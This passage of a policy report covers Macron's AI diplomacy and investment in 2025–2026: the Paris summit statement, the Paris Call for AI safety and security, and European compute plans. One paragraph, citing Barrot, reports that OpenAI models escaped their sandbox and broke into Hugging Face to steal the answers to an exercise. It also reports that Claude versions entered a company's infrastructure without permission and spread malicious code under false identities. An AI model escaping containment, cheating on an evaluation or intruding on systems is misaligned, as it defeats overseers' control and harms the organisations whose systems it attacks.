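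Building quickly also has drawbacks for people nearby. The plans include 613 backup generators, and residents told AFP that they feared pollution, disruption and the loss of the quiet they had moved there for. The mayor expects the project to bring in millions of euros a year for a village whose annual budget is €650,000, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. By October, the project already faced six legal challenges (Blot, 2026, *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*), which could undo the benefit of a faster permit.

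Among the other large pledges, Fluidstack abandoned its €10 billion supercomputer, while MGX doubled the planned capacity of its project to three gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). Brookfield raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion and added a second site, as listed in Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. Brookfield's increase offset Fluidstack's withdrawal on paper, but by late 2026 France had land, permits and grid agreements for some very large projects and very little of the computing capacity promised in the headline figure.

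The money may also buy only limited sovereignty. A data centre near Paris runs on French electricity and under French law, and a foreign owner cannot move it abroad. But Bloomberg expects the new centres to rely on American chips and cloud services, and the biggest investor is an Emirati fund that also backs Stargate. Macron seems to have recognised the problem. By November 2026, he wanted part of Europe's computing capacity reserved for European companies, alongside a new goal of one gigawatt by the end of 2028, according to Njeh (2026) in *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*.

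### The summit statement and Current AI

On the second day the governments published their statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, India and all 27 EU member states, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later gave a figure of 61 countries.

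The signatories set six priorities in a non-binding statement: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and coordinated international governance. Its more practical parts include a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and an International Energy Agency observatory to track AI's energy use. The summit was also the first in the series to discuss AI and energy, although France was trying to attract data centres at the same time.

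The most concrete project was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which became the foundation Current AI. It started with $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years to fund open data, open-source tools and ways of holding AI systems to account. This project came closest to what Macron had said in 2018 about openness and algorithms that citizens could trust. Its initial funding was less than 0.5 percent of the investment he announced the same week.

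### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign

The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but a spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address the harder questions AI raises for national security. The second objection is supported by the text, which does not contain the phrase "national security". The first is weaker. The passage on governance is vague and mostly welcomes discussions under way elsewhere, but Britain had itself drafted a declaration at Bletchley that created no new institution.

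Some observers suspected that Britain was following Washington when it declined to sign the summit declaration. The British government denied this, and it did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with the reason it had given for not signing. Neither fact rules out that it also wanted to please the new American administration.

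The United States gave no detailed explanation, so its reasons have to be inferred. The best evidence is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and complained that EU rules burdened American companies. He wanted American AI to remain the world standard and to be free of what he called ideological bias, and he cautioned other countries against partnering with authoritarian governments.

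The United States therefore probably disliked the statement's emphasis on inclusion, sustainability and UN processes, and perhaps its warning about market concentration, since the dominant companies are American. China's signature may also have contributed to the US refusal. Weakness on frontier safety is very unlikely to have been the reason, because Vance objected to the kind of international oversight that a stronger text would have involved. Britain, by contrast, wanted more on security.

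Vance also welcomed the deregulatory mood he found at the conference, and Macron's view was similar, but they differed over the purpose of rules. Macron told the summit that AI needed international rules to move forward, and that these would help innovation by preventing a patchwork of national ones. He had made a similar argument in 2018, when he said that people would reject a technology they could not trust.

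### Critics and defenders

Dario Amodei, head of the American frontier model developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thanked the French government for its efforts but thought that leaders needed to move much faster on security risks, economic disruption and keeping democracies ahead of autocracies, because AI systems might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. Bengio also thought the summit had missed its chance. He valued its work on health and the environment but argued that those benefits depended on taking the risks of frontier models seriously.

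Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticised the lack of safety commitments. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, saw the draft statement as a step back from Bletchley and urged governments not to sign it. Amodei's company competes with Mistral, and a focus on frontier risk may suit an established developer that can afford the tests. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had no competing product, and the comparison of the two declarations supports their criticism.

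Macron's defenders judged the summit by its effect on Europe's ambitions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Bloomberg in 2026 that the summit had "fundamentally changed the conversation in Europe". He was probably right, though OpenAI stood to gain if Europe became more interested in building AI than in regulating it.

Bouverot's case for a wider agenda is stronger, but it explains only why France added subjects. The statement could have included a paragraph on testing frontier models alongside those on jobs and energy, and 22 of the signatories had already accepted the reasons for such testing at Bletchley. Given what Vance said, the paragraph probably would not have persuaded the United States to sign, but it might have answered part of Britain's objection. In November 2026, Macron signed the Paris Call, which addressed the risks that the summit statement had left out.

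## From the summit to the Paris Call, 2025 to 2026

The next summit in the series took place in New Delhi in February 2026. In his speech there, Macron answered American critics of European rules by saying that Europe was not blindly focused on regulation and was a safe place to innovate and invest. He also promised to press for the protection of children online during France's presidency of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. By the time he hosted the G7 leaders at Evian in June, an American order had made another subject more pressing.

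### The American cut-off and the Evian G7

In the week before the Evian summit, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline on 12 June to comply. Newsday (2026) reported that officials had raised a possible security issue, which the company did not think justified the order.

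Another state had cut off access to an important technology, and no European law could restore it. Macron had been talking about technological sovereignty since 2018 with this kind of event in mind. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the order showed that Europe, Canada and others could end up in "an extremely vulnerable position".

Macron responded on 17 June, after a working lunch with the other G7 leaders, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other heads of AI companies. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist". These two views are compatible, because a rule based on nationality does not stop Americans from using a dangerous model to attack computer networks. The rule may keep the model from some foreign spies and criminals,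 but it also shuts out allied security agencies.

He proposed that democracies cooperate on access and security, with the common aim of keeping advanced systems from authoritarian regimes. He said their security agencies should start, so that governments could work together smoothly on cybersecurity. The talks also explored supplying the models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), and Macron discussed options directly with Amodei.

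This was a narrower group than the one he had gathered in Paris sixteen months earlier, when China signed the summit statement. It is also hard to reconcile with French support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot keep an authoritarian government from using such a model, even if it refuses that government an account.

Macron had little to bargain with. He warned that American AI companies might lose value if they could switch off access like a light. This is plausible, since customers pay less for a service they may lose without notice, but the warning is persuasive only if those customers can go elsewhere. He therefore added that France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

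The companies also wanted a common arrangement. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyse risks impartially. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, described the consensus at the lunch as "we need something". By July Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, so at least one allied government body could use the model within weeks of the order. That resembles access for trusted partners, but it did not protect ordinary European customers against another such order.

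### The Security Council and the September call

Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who as digital minister in 2023 had defended the government over Cédric O, describes two sets of incidents in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). In the first, between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing models, to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. In the second, several versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to spread malicious code using false identities.

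Barrot concluded that models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and that they were a real threat when they did. He also thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every incident. France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined remotely. It was the first time the Council had summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

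These incidents raise a problem for the position France took in 2023, when it wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself to codes of conduct. The OpenAI models did the damage while working on an exercise, and nobody had used them for a bad purpose, so a law on uses would hardly have applied.

In his speech at the United Nations that month, Macron stressed the capacity to audit models. Villani had also wanted public auditors in 2018, but to check systems such as recruitment sites for bias. Auditing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes much more: access before release, specialists who know how to draw them out, and enough compute to run the tests. A government without these has to rely on what the developer tells it.

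In September 2026, two days before the Security Council met, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region had access to trusted evaluation. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed agreed capability thresholds.

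The launch list had the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. France, Britain, Japan, India, the United States and China had not signed.

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, had not commented by 23 September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which cautioned that declining to sign was different from opposing the principle. Without an official explanation, the best guide to France's reasons is the declaration that Macron hosted seven weeks later. Its signatories cite the September call approvingly, so France probably did not object to all of it, but they leave out its two most demanding ideas, mandatory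 testing before release and a new international institution. France may have disliked those ideas, preferred to lead an initiative of its own, or both. Its Security Council meeting was only two days away, and Macron has liked to host such efforts since he proposed a climate-style panel for AI in 2018.

### What the Paris Call contains

Macron held a meeting at the Élysée, the presidential palace, on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which went online that evening.

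The first commitment is for governments, researchers and developers to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. The framework is to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". The 2025 summit statement had not covered such risks.

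The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models, and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results. They did not settle who decides which findings are sensitive. Details of how a model helped with a biological weapon should stay secret, but a developer could also call a result sensitive just because it was embarrassing.

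In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, overseen by those authorities and independently evaluated. In France this largely means obeying the AI Act, including the duties for models that Macron opposed in 2023, while signatories in countries with no such standards have nothing yet to comply with. Governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, even across borders, but they do not say who that should be.

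Developers make more specific promises under the same heading. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and put in place mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That phrase matters because the July incident with OpenAI's models happened during an exercise, and rules that apply only after a product goes on sale would not cover such cases. The promise cannot cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. For these, developers only acknowledge the risk that someone will remove the safeguards, for example by "abliteration", altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

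The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets companies continue their current practices, and a company that doesn't admit outside evaluators could cite it to justify keeping them out.

The third commitment covers warnings. The signatories want rapid alert systems and see value in a common way of classifying incidents. They would share information, between companies as well as with governments, about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of severe harm. They will explore whether this needs a new mechanism. Governments also commit to secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

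Alerts are supposed to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, and France has some work to do on its own before it can set an example. Loupia (2026) reports in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October. The cybersecurity law that would impose security duties on French companies was still awaiting debate in the full National Assembly, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

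The September call and the Paris Call overlap, but neither is simply a stronger version of the other:

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory, with independent evaluation | No specific duty; developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Alerts and information sharing; a new mechanism left open |
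| International institution | UN members to explore one | None proposed |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Not mentioned | Promised by developers, including during training |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Confidential channels promised by governments |
| Signatories | 20 countries at launch and the European Commission | 9 countries and 9 companies |

### Who signed, and whether it has teeth

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, named France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories. All except France had backed the September call. The official list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Britain's signature is the most notable, since it had refused to sign the summit statement partly because it wanted more on security.

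The Dutch list names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc also counted Japan's Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, so Macron overstated the result when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". Germany, Spain and the European Commission had signed the September call but are also missing. The Commission's absence is a practical weakness because the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

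The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement and contained no shared limits on risk. Indeed, the signatories set no penalties or deadlines, and no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop. They cited the companies' Seoul commitments as groundwork but did not include the shared thresholds that governments had promised there. Without such a threshold, a developer can evaluate a model, publish the findings and release the model regardless of the results.

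Barrot had given another reason for doubt ten days earlier. The Paris Call asks OpenAI and Anthropic for further promises, but he had pointed out that the summer's serious incidents happened even though both companies had already promised to make their models more secure.

The text still has some merit. More governments backed the September call, but no companies did, and only companies can build a shutdown mechanism into a training run. A public promise also gives employees, journalists and investors something to hold a developer to, as the Seoul commitments did. LawZero, the safety organisation Yoshua Bengio founded, was among the research groups that supported the text. Bengio had criticised both the 2025 summit and France's position on the AI Act, so his organisation's support suggests that the change of subject was real. A binding law would address CeSIA's point about limits, but the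 text does not.

### Bans to protect children

Macron demanded bans more readily where AI threatened children. The day after the Paris Call, he presented a separate declaration at the Peace Forum, published as the Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). Dozens of countries signed it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), and attendees were told that children must never be exposed to untested models.

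The much longer list of signatories is easy to understand, since protecting children is popular everywhere and does little to set governments back in the race to build frontier models. It also fits Macron's old preference for regulating uses, because a ban can apply to a product or a type of content without restricting the underlying model. The demand for testing goes beyond regulating uses. A general model reaches children through homework helpers, games and chatbots that its developer may never have seen, so someone has to examine the model itself as well as each product.

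### One gigawatt and a European laboratory

The safety diplomacy coincided with a new drive for investment. Njeh reported in November that Macron's goal was one gigawatt of European computing capacity by the end of 2028. This would cost about €50 billion over five years.

That price per gigawatt is close to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' estimate for France. By the group's estimate, one gigawatt shared across Europe would equal about 2% of American capacity. It would not close the gap with the United States, but it could give European developers and researchers reserve computing capacity that a foreign government could not cut off by closing an account. They would still depend on American chips, which the US government could also withhold.

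Finding the money depends more on political will than on wealth. The plan would need €10 billion a year, about a thirtieth of the €300 billion in European savings that Macron says finances the American economy each year. However, savers send their money there for the returns, and would need a reason to invest in a European data centre instead.

On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, co-chaired a "Tech Creators" summit at the Élysée. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) lists the companies at its centre as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Mistral is the only one whose main business is AI models. The others make products such as aircraft, cars, telecoms networks, business software and the machines that print advanced chips. They matter to Macron's plan as customers and suppliers, because a European model developer needs large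 companies to buy from it. The participants' *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026) is about industry and is separate from the similarly named safety declaration of November.

The most concrete result was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. This is a sensible response to the problems with the language model Bloom, which lacked such backing, but a laboratory alone will not bring in customers.

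Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland joined EFAI but are not on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. Only Finland and the Netherlands joined France in both, so Macron's partners for building AI differed from his partners for controlling it. The day after the summit, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he had urged Europe to speed up and keep pace with the United States and China.

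### After Macron

The constitution bars Macron from a third consecutive term, so the winner of the 2027 presidential election will decide how much of this policy survives. Édouard Philippe, a declared candidate since 2024, commissioned the Villani report as Macron's prime minister. The first phase of the Fouju campus and the one-gigawatt goal are both due in 2028, under the next president. A successor could ignore the Paris Call without legal consequences, but the data centres would be harder to abandon because investors will have signed contracts and started building by then.
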